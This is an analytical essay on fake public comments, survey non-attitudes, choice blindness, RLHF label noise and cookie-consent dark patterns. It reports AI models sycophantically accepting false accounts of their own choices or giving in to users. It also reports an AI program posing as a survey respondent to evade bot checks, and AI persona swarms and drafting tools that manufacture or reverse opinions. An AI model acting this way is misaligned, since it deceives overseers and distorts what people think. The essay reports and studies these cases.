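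*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he did not answer questions about who paid. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that the company had contacted over half a million people from its "database of advocates". If so, about 4% of them responded, so the number of emails alone doesn't suggest that anyone faked them.

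Some of the emails looked strange. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura describes one that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Several others had different names but came from the same CiviClick address, although a service that forwards mail for real people might also produce that pattern.

The newspaper first reported that an AI platform had generated the comments. Clevinger then said that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, though CiviClick offers it to clients and uses it elsewhere in the product. He would not explain how the company produced the comments or found the people named on them, citing confidentiality agreements. His denial may be true, but it doesn't settle who sent the emails, because people can forge letters without AI and a resident can use a chatbot to write a letter that says exactly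 what she thinks.

### What five replies can show

Agency staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments and asked whether they had sent a message or authorised someone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is 60%, which would come to 12,000 false comments out of 20,000. But that calculation ignores the 167 people who didn't reply. If we assume nothing about them, then at one extreme all of them sent their messages, and at the other none did:

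Lowest possible share of false attributions = 3/172 ≈ 2%

Highest possible share = (3 + 167)/172 ≈ 99%

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should report ranges like this before adding assumptions to narrow them. The gap between the two figures equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 97 percentage points. Writing to all 20,000 people would not have narrowed the gap if they had replied at the same rate.

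Forgery could be more or less common among the people who didn't reply than among those who did. Invented people can't reply, so many of the missing replies may belong to forged letters. But someone who is angry to find her name on a letter has more reason to answer than someone who clicked a link and moved on. Even if the five were as good as a random draw from the 172, the sample is so small that the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

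The 172 may also differ from the other commenters. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency contacted them after reviewing the emails' language and metadata. If staff picked the most suspicious messages, the share of false comments would be higher among the 172 than in the whole batch.

Clevinger suggested that the three people might have forgotten, since they were answering long after the campaign. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but people do forget things they click. If all three forgot, even the 2% minimum no longer holds. The check produced three credible reports of false attribution and two of genuine authorship. The agency was right to say that it could not reach a definitive conclusion about the batch.

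Others were less careful. A coalition of city and county associations told legislators that "many" people had disowned the messages, according to a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159* (2026). An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), referred to a "flood of fake comments". That may be correct, but the check is equally consistent with almost all of the comments being real.

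Supporters of the rules later built a website, Public Comment Search, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can look themselves up. It more cautiously describes the residents as people who "may or may not have authorized" the use of their names. The site could raise the number of known forgeries, but it can't show what share of the comments were forged, because people who remember sending the comment they find have little reason to write in.

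A smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area gives a more reliable minimum for the share of letters that were falsely attributed. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company paid by a business group, the Bay Area Council, sent at least 85 letters to the regional air district about a rule phasing out gas water heaters. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters sent in their names. If the batch was 85 letters and included those ten, at least about 12% of it was falsely attributed. The group also denied using AI in this case.

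### A manufactured no

The South Coast emails opposed the rules, so if they were fake, somebody faked public opposition. A flawed refusal to connect an inbox at least gives nobody a new right. Rulemaking is different because a regulator doesn't need each resident's permission to tax a furnace. It reads comments as evidence of what the public wants and what a rule will cost, so forged opposition can mislead it as badly as forged support and harm the people who breathe the air.

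It isn't clear that the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", though in a sponsored article about his own campaign. The board also faced other pressures. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the board meeting, many worried about the cost of new appliances. Still, the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides.

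Some of the opposition had real authors but was still misleading. LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* describes nearly identical letters from several local governments, drafted by a consultant for a business federation. Some local governments passed resolutions, also drafted by the consultant, that wrongly called the updated rules a "ban". The officials were entitled to speak for their cities, but they may not have understood the rules.

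Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, they would have come from roughly one resident in 850, and a campaign against the rules had recruited those residents. The emails would have deserved an answer on the merits, but they couldn't have shown that the region opposed the rules.

### Eighteen million fake comments

The largest known case predates today's language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The commission received 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of them fake. An opinion article in The Contrarian, *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, cites these figures and blames the broadband industry.

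The New York attorney general reported in 2021 that there were fake comments on both sides. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, often with prizes, and many of those firms made up people's agreement. More than 9 million other fake comments favoured keeping the rules, and one college student had sent most of these, using software to generate the names.

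The investigators could establish this because they had legal powers to demand the marketing firms' records. The South Coast agency had five replies.

Thousands of identical letters are a clue that somebody organised them, but a language model can easily word each one differently. California state senator Christopher Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public comment has relied on it taking some effort to express an opinion. People who don't care rarely make that effort. If software removes it, a long and thoughtful letter is no better evidence of concern than a click.

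Cabaldon wrote a law in response, and California's governor signed it on 30 September 2026. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person engaged with a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, at a volume an ordinary person might manage. The prohibition covers only forgery that uses AI, so if Clevinger's denial is accurate, it wouldn't have applied to the South Coast emails even if all of them were forged. Other laws might have applied.

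Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials can't tell genuine bulk mail from fraud without questioning the senders. This is a serious drawback of any audit that verifies authors. Californians may also comment at local meetings under an alias, so a comment with a false name can still have a real author.

### Approving a message written by software

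The Contrarian article is mainly about a letter that its author nearly sent. In August 2026 she visited the website of a group that wanted California's attorney general to drop his lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The site offered to help her write to him and asked about a time when she had struggled to find work. She typed a sentence thanking him for trying to block the merger. The software then emailed her a draft in her name that described a memory of unemployment she had never mentioned and urged him to drop his opposition.

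The site let her review the draft, and she noticed that it said the opposite of what she believed. If she had skimmed it and pressed Send, she would have counted as a confirmation in the South Coast check. She is a real person, the email address is hers, and she would have said yes if an official had asked whether she sent a letter. To catch the mistake, an official would have had to ask what she thought she was sending.

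One opponent's experience doesn't show how often the software reversed people's views, and a supporter of the merger might have welcomed the help. The software company's founder calls the letters "AI-assisted". That may be fair when the sender reads the draft and agrees with it, but the term is hard to apply to a draft that contradicts what the person typed.

### Survey answers from machines

Researchers who run online surveys face a similar problem, because they never meet the people they pay to answer questions. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that fills in surveys while posing as a person, and reported in 2025 that it evaded detection 99.8% of the time. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. 404 Media covered the result in *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

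The 99.8% figure is the chance that a fake respondent passes, not the share of respondents who are fake. If 1% of those who attempt a survey are machines, and nearly all humans pass too, then about 1% of the accepted answers come from machines.

Even a small share of fake responses can reverse a close result. If 510 of 1,000 people support a policy and 490 oppose it, adding 21 fake opponents would create a false majority against it.

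Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood overstated the threat by treating three separate risks as one. First, a person may use a language model to help write her answers. Second, she may give a survey link to a program that answers for her. Third, a program may have its own account on a survey company's panel and take surveys without any human involved. They say that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that a program of the third kind would also have to build up a believable account history and pass checks on its device and behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that he withheld his code, so nobody else can test the central claim.

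Someone who gets help wording a response may still be giving her own opinion. If she hands over the survey link to have it completed for her, she hasn't answered at all. When a program responds from its own account, there may be no person whose opinion the response could represent.

One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. Neither fact refutes the reply's argument. Westwood showed that a program can pass the checks within a survey, but Rothschild and colleagues are right that this doesn't establish how many programs are taking surveys, or whether one could remain on a well-run panel for months.

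Another study with authors from Prolific looked for AI chatbots in online survey data, and Retraction Watch summarised its answer as "not yet" in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who was not involved, called the work rigorous but said that organised human fraud was part of a broader problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman traced some apparent bots to people abroad, with little English, who were answering for money. Answers like these come from real people, but not the people the researcher thinks she is surveying.

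### Coordinated AI personas

In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* about "malicious AI swarms", large groups of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities and memories, join online communities, adapt to the replies they get, and create the appearance of a consensus. Real people may then go along with what looks like the majority view.

This is mainly a forecast of what such systems could do, and the Californian cases don't confirm it. Cabaldon told the Assembly committee that "AI swarming has emerged as a real problem" and cited the South Coast emails, whose sender denies using AI to write them. The law states that the threat "is not theoretical" and gives as an example British services that write objections to planning applications. But the people who use one of those services, Objector, are real and do want to object. A couple in Kent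 designed it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home.

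## Survey answers and ratings with no settled opinion behind them

A real person can answer a survey question herself without having had an opinion before she was asked. The company behind the email assistant might ask its users, "Do you agree that the assistant should learn from users' messages so that it can improve?" Psychologists who study surveys, notably Roger Tourangeau, divide answering into four steps. A user works out what the question means, searches her memory for anything relevant, forms a judgement from what she finds, and fits that judgement to one of the answers on offer.

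She can still answer if any of these steps goes wrong. She may think "learn" means remembering that she likes short replies. She may never have thought about the subject, in which case her only argument is the phrase "so that it can improve". If the form offers only "agree" and "disagree", she will probably tick one to be helpful or to get to the next page.

### Answers that change between interviews

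In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same people answered the same policy questions roughly every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

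Drifting opinions don't explain the changed answers, because someone's second answer would then have predicted her third better than her first answer did, and it didn't. Converse found that a simple model fitted this pattern, in which a "hard core" of people hold fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and a little less well for the others. He estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on the housing and power question. The random answers became known as non-attitudes.

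On this model, if a share s of people have fixed opinions, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is thirteen in twenty, s is about 30%. Asking three times doesn't cleanly separate the two groups either, because a quarter of the people who answer at random will give the same answer all three times by chance. If 20% of people have opinions and 80% don't, half of those who give the same answer all three times are answering at random.

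Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that vague wording caused most of the instability in these interviews. Converse had anticipated this objection. He picked out people who had brought up a subject themselves, such as race, elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much more stable, which suggested that the questions worked for people who cared about it. Achen could still be partly right, since people who follow a subject are also better at guessing what a vague question means. In either case, a pollster can learn very little from a single answer by someone who has never thought about the matter.

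### Opinions on laws that don't exist

George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to the university's news item *Vanity Fair* (2019). The share fell to about one in ten when interviewers first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion.

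*Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) repeated the exercise with three invented issues and concluded that much of the effect comes from pressure to answer, which depends on how interviewers ask the question and handle "don't know". The company's two-box survey puts a lot of that pressure on respondents.

The polling firm YouGov later asked the British public about the same act. As Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, 9% wanted to repeal it and 9% to keep it. The British study *Fictitious issues revisited* found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on invented policies, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. Ignorance alone doesn't explain these answers. Having just claimed to follow politics, people may have found it awkward to admit that they had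 never heard of the policy.

Some of these people may have been expressing an opinion about something else. Someone who distrusts government might favor repealing any act with "public affairs" in its name. Her answer shows her distrust, but it would be absurd to call it a mandate to repeal the act.

### Agreement and wording

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Researchers can detect this by giving a statement to one random half of a sample and its reverse to the other half. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this with Americans in work collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one half, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. In the other half, about 57% agreed with the reverse. These add up to 117%, so unless the two halves differed by chance, at least 17% of people would have agreed with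 whichever version they got.

A campaigner on either side could have commissioned one version of that question and announced a clear majority. The company's question also begins "Do you agree", and nobody at the company has a reason to commission the opposite wording.

Wording can also affect answers when people are giving ratings rather than agreeing with a statement. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same help.

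The exact percentage doesn't mean much with only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. One pair is debatable because the first version asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for "detailed steps" and leaves that reassurance out. A rater who scored those two versions differently may have had good reason to. The scores of 100 and 0 for the reactor pair are harder to defend.

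### Defending a choice one didn't make

Experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden suggest that asking people to explain an answer is a poor way to check whether they made it up on the spot.

In the first study, published in 2005, an experimenter showed each participant pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. The later article *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% still counted as missed after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

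*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions instead of preferences about faces, which are a matter of taste and had no consequences for the participants. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated positions on current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned that page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. A person who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

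The experimenters then asked participants to read some answers aloud and explain them. Slightly more than half of the reversals went uncorrected, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to correct the reversals than anyone else.

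These people had at least some opinions, since they corrected nearly half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. The further their original answer was from the middle of the scale, the more likely they were to notice, although they still missed 31% of the reversals of the most extreme answers. People who called themselves politically active were better at catching reversals on current controversies than on general principles. Some people who didn't correct a reversal may still have had an opinion but trusted the paper more than their memory.

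That trust can mislead anyone who checks consent by asking people afterwards. If the company shows our user a log with her name and "Accept" on it and asks why she agreed, she may give a sensible reason even if the log is wrong. The two Californians who confirmed their emails to the air-quality agency were probably telling the truth, but their confirmation would have been stronger evidence if they had described the message before seeing it.

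A false record may also change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes like an option more in the seconds after an experimenter has swapped it for the one they chose. Hall and Johansson's group later found that reversing people's answers on political issues shifted how they intended to vote. A company that keeps telling users they chose to share their email may make some of them glad to have shared it.

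### Fifty annotators and two hundred swaps

AI companies collect huge numbers of opinions to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they pay annotators to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

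Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when their choices are swapped. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, and each compared twenty pairs of AI answers. After some of the comparisons, he showed them one of the answers on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected.

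Out of 200 swaps, annotators reported 18, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the fifty didn't report any. The written justifications fell into four groups.

| What the justification did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

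The third row shows the most striking example of choice blindness. One annotator chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page displayed a rival answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

The second row is more common, and it weakens the headline figure. These people described the merits of one answer while looking at the other, so they evidently remembered what they had liked, and perhaps hardly glanced at the new page. They had a preference and didn't report that it had been recorded wrongly. In a questionnaire at the end, some annotators described the swapping accurately, including nine who had never objected to it. Wu replies that an annotator who notices and keeps quiet leaves the same false label as one who doesn't notice. That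 is true if somebody falsifies labels and relies on annotators to complain.

But in ordinary RLHF, the company stores the annotator's click, and usually nobody asks her to justify it. Wu swapped the answers after the click, so his experiment doesn't show that the clicks were wrong, or that the same people would have clicked differently the next day. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional platforms often keep both in view, which would make a swap easier to spot. The sample was small, and language models sorted the justifications, though Wu says he checked their classifications by hand.

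Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected him, but they could do so by rereading their own reasons in the conversation. When he had them choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, accepted his false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When he described their choice correctly but said he thought the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

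### Why a standard check can miss bad labels

Wu then tested how much damage false labels would do, using about 160,000 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic instead of the labels from his human study. He reversed between 10% and 50% of the comparisons at random and trained reward models on the result.

A reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores stands for how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. In the usual mathematical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds:

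gap = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

If 90% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The gap falls by more than half, to about 1.05, but A still comes out ahead.

Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it ranks the preferred answer first, so they can miss a shrinking gap. The table compares this worked example with the fall in accuracy Wu measured in the smaller of his two models.

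| Labels reversed | Gap in the worked example | Fall in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | none |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved after he reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, since a chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer will give the same one whatever the margin. So Wu also tested selection by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, taking the one each reward model scored highest, and scoring those answers with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as he reversed more labels and disappeared at 50%, yet the faulty reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, indicating an improvement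 that hadn't happened. But at 50% the labels are pure noise and accuracy is no better than chance, so the ordinary accuracy check would have revealed the problem in this most extreme case.

Wu's most worrying result is that wrong labels change a reward model more when they fall on close calls. Reversing a random 30% of labels made the smaller reward model disagree with the one trained on clean labels on about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% that were the closest calls made it disagree on 40%. Close calls are presumably also where people's answers depend most on wording, mood and layout. But both reward models were tiny by commercial standards, and larger ones may be less affected.

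### No preference, or one made on the spot?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences before working out how to combine them. They distinguish three kinds of answer from a genuine preference. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. A constructed preference is one the person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact comes from an error in doing the task, such as not reading the response being rated or misunderstanding the scale.

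They also found 44 cases in another dataset, PRISM, where someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts, and 1 as a genuine opinion that hadn't yet settled. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

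These cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Classifying them as non-attitudes also assumes that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. People using PRISM often scored several chatbots' replies to their opening message side by side, so someone might have given "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 100 next to three bad replies and 10 next to three charming ones. Those scores would reflect a preference formed by comparison, but they would still be a poor guide to what the person thinks of the greeting on its own.

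Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and took their majority vote on whether each of the 150 requests in PluriHarms was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or about 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The average ratings of the two halves differ by over 13 points, which the abstract presents as the effect of filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much.

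It is also doubtful that the filter removes people without opinions. It measures how much a person's ratings vary among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random groups of requests. Someone who rates every request about self-harm as very harmful therefore counts as more consistent than someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions, though the second person may have thought harder about it. The less consistent raters judged requests less harmful on average, but careful distinctions could produce that pattern as well as carelessness could. The verdicts therefore depend on whose ratings the developers keep, but the discarded ratings may still reflect real opinions.

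### Does the noise average out?

Defenders of polls and ratings reply that individual confusion doesn't matter much in a large group. The best-known version of this argument is in Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992). If people without opinions answer at random, their errors cancel out, and the average reflects the views of those who have thought about the question. Converse himself was later fairly hopeful about such work.

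The argument is sound if the errors are independent of each other and don't favour either side. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people have an opinion on a proposal, 80 for it and 120 against. If the other 800 toss coins, 400 of them say yes, and the poll finds 48% in favour. That overstates support, which is 40% among people with opinions, but correctly shows a majority against. Now suppose the question begins "Do you agree" and this wording leads 60% of the 800 to say yes. The poll then finds a 56% majority in favour. As with the big "Accept" button, a larger sample wouldn't correct the bias.

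Averaging helps even less when the answers are meant to give permission, because a user who answered at random hasn't made a decision about her own email, even if the average is correct.

But someone who has thought a great deal about a question can still give unstable answers. John Zaller, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that people hold many considerations about politics, often conflicting, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of settings has a real though weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. If our user badly wants both the email feature and privacy, she might accept on Monday and refuse on Thursday without being confused about what she wants.

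This ambivalence doesn't make her consent invalid. People marry, change jobs and agree to surgery despite serious doubts. If she understood on Monday that the company would train on her messages, and could easily have refused, then she consented on Monday and withdrew on Thursday, and the company should act on both decisions. If she thought "learn" meant remembering her taste for short replies, her consent would have been invalid even if she had given the same answer on both days.

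## Clicks on screens designed to obtain agreement

A user who has firmly decided not to share her email may still be recorded as agreeing to share it because of how the company designed the window. The best evidence of this comes from cookie pop-ups. Cookies are small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, and advertisers can use them to follow people from site to site. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, many more sites began asking visitors to accept them. Quantcast, a company that supplies the pop-ups, reported a consent rate of over 90% after a billion requests (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*).

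Quantcast is a consent management platform. Its code displays the consent pop-up, stores the visitor's answer in her browser, and passes it to advertisers, who learn only whether she said yes. Researchers call a screen a dark pattern if it steers people towards a choice by hiding the alternatives, making them harder to choose, or describing them inaccurately.

### What European law requires

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants, expressed through a statement or a clear action. The person must be able to refuse without suffering for it, know who will use her data and why, and be able to agree to one purpose without agreeing to the others. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. These rules cover most of the channel conditions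 but barely address whether the company produced the wish.

In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice applied these standards to Planet49, a German company that ran an online prize draw. The entry form had a pre-ticked box that allowed cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether a user had left it on purpose or had never noticed it.

A year later, the court considered proof of consent in a case about the phone company Orange Romania. Sales staff had ticked a box on paper contracts to say that customers agreed to the company keeping copies of their identity documents. Customers who objected had to fill in an extra form. The court held that a signature on such a contract did not by itself prove consent, and that the company had to show the customer had actively agreed.

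### Pre-ticked boxes

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, measured the effect of pre-ticked boxes. Over four months, they showed different cookie notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Two of the notices let visitors choose among categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, and differed only in whether the boxes were pre-ticked. Among visitors who accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were pre-ticked and 0.16% when they weren't.

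Those percentages leave out everyone who ignored the notice or changed only some of the boxes. Each notice went to about 4,000 people. When the boxes started out ticked, roughly 1,150 people, or a little over a quarter, accepted everything, compared with two people when the boxes started out empty.

A visitor who pressed "Submit" without touching the boxes accepted everything on one screen and refused everything on the other. The default therefore produced the refusals as much as the acceptances, and the refusals do not show that almost everybody objected to cookies. When another version gave "Accept" and "Decline" buttons equal prominence, more visitors accepted than declined.

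Utz and colleagues compared their results with about three million records from Cookiebot, another consent management platform. In those records, 98.84% of visitors accepted on sites where the boxes were already ticked, compared with 5.59% on sites where they were empty. The gap is too big to dismiss, although the sites had chosen their own designs, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

The researchers also asked visitors why they had clicked. Of the 61 who had, 44 said the notice annoyed them and 16 thought the site wouldn't work otherwise. When asked what would happen if they declined, 28 of 94 people wrongly expected to lose access to the site. A refusal button does little for people who believe this. Very few visitors took the survey, so these proportions may not be typical.

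### The missing refusal button

Nouwens and colleagues tested the effect of moving the refusal button to a later page. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into the websites they visited, and each person answered 32 pop-ups. Taking "Reject all" off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The same people saw both designs, so differences in their preferences can't explain the result. They could still refuse by going to the next page, but in 93.1% of interactions they never went past the first.

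The experiment also tested bundling, in which one button covers every purpose and every company. When the first page listed the purposes or companies separately, acceptance fell by 8 to 20 percentage points. The largest drop came from listing only the companies. People may have better understood what they were agreeing to, or the list may have alarmed them, since some of the names, copied from real websites, were strings of random letters. Participants agreed to particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers.

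The study had only forty participants, most of them young and university-educated. The researchers told them to answer according to their preferences, which probably made them more careful than usual. When they later saw a chart of their answers, eleven said it differed to some degree from what they ideally wanted.

Consent pop-ups on websites usually lacked a refusal button. Nouwens and colleagues examined pop-ups on 680 popular British sites in 2019 and found that only 11.8% required a clear act of consent, made refusing as easy as accepting, and had no pre-ticked boxes. About one in six sites counted merely visiting as consent.

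Compliance has improved since then. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. The share complying with the requirement to offer a "reject all" button rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. Their software missed about half of the banners that people found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

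Compliance was higher in countries with more active regulators. France fined Google 150 million euros for making the refusal option hard to find, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023), and Google then changed its banner across the EU. Dimova and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to website owners rather than to consent management platforms. They found a refusal button on 55.16% of pages using the platform Cookiebot and 13.39% of pages using a rival called Cookies Consent.

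### Mild and aggressive pressure

A company can also put several obstacles in a row. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told nearly 2,000 American adults that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan that they would eventually have to pay for. The study varied what people had to do to decline the plan. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and people who wanted to decline then had to say that they didn't want to protect their data. The aggressive version added screens of information about identity theft that people had to wait through, and a confusingly worded final question.

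Strahilevitz presented the results to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022). The last column of the table is based on the assumption that anyone who accepted on the plain screen would also have accepted on the others.

| Screen | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | Share of those acceptances that the plain screen would not have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% | none |
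| Mild pressure | 26% | 25% | 56% |
| Aggressive pressure | 42% | 37% | 70% |

The first two columns differ because some participants abandoned the experiment. The gap in the bottom row implies that about one in eight people under aggressive pressure did so. A company that counted only completed answers would miss these people, although they may have left as a way of saying no.

Mild pressure may be more useful to a company than aggressive pressure, even though it was less effective. According to the University of Chicago Law School, people in the mild group were less likely to react with anger. The screen's design seems to have produced more than half of their acceptances, yet the company would have seen little sign of a problem in complaints or departures.

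Repeated prompts can also produce false consent, even when each one looks fair. Suppose an unwilling visitor has a 5% chance of accepting a pop-up each time it appears, through impatience or a slip of the thumb. If the site remembers a yes but asks again on every visit after a no, the chance that she has accepted by her twentieth visit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes the visits are independent, which they may not be, but the site will still record nineteen refusals followed by one slip as consent.

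### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

In the best-known American case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming video. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent, partly through checkout buttons that didn't make clear that pressing them would start a subscription. It also alleged that cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages, and that staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon denied breaking the law and said that joining and leaving were simple.

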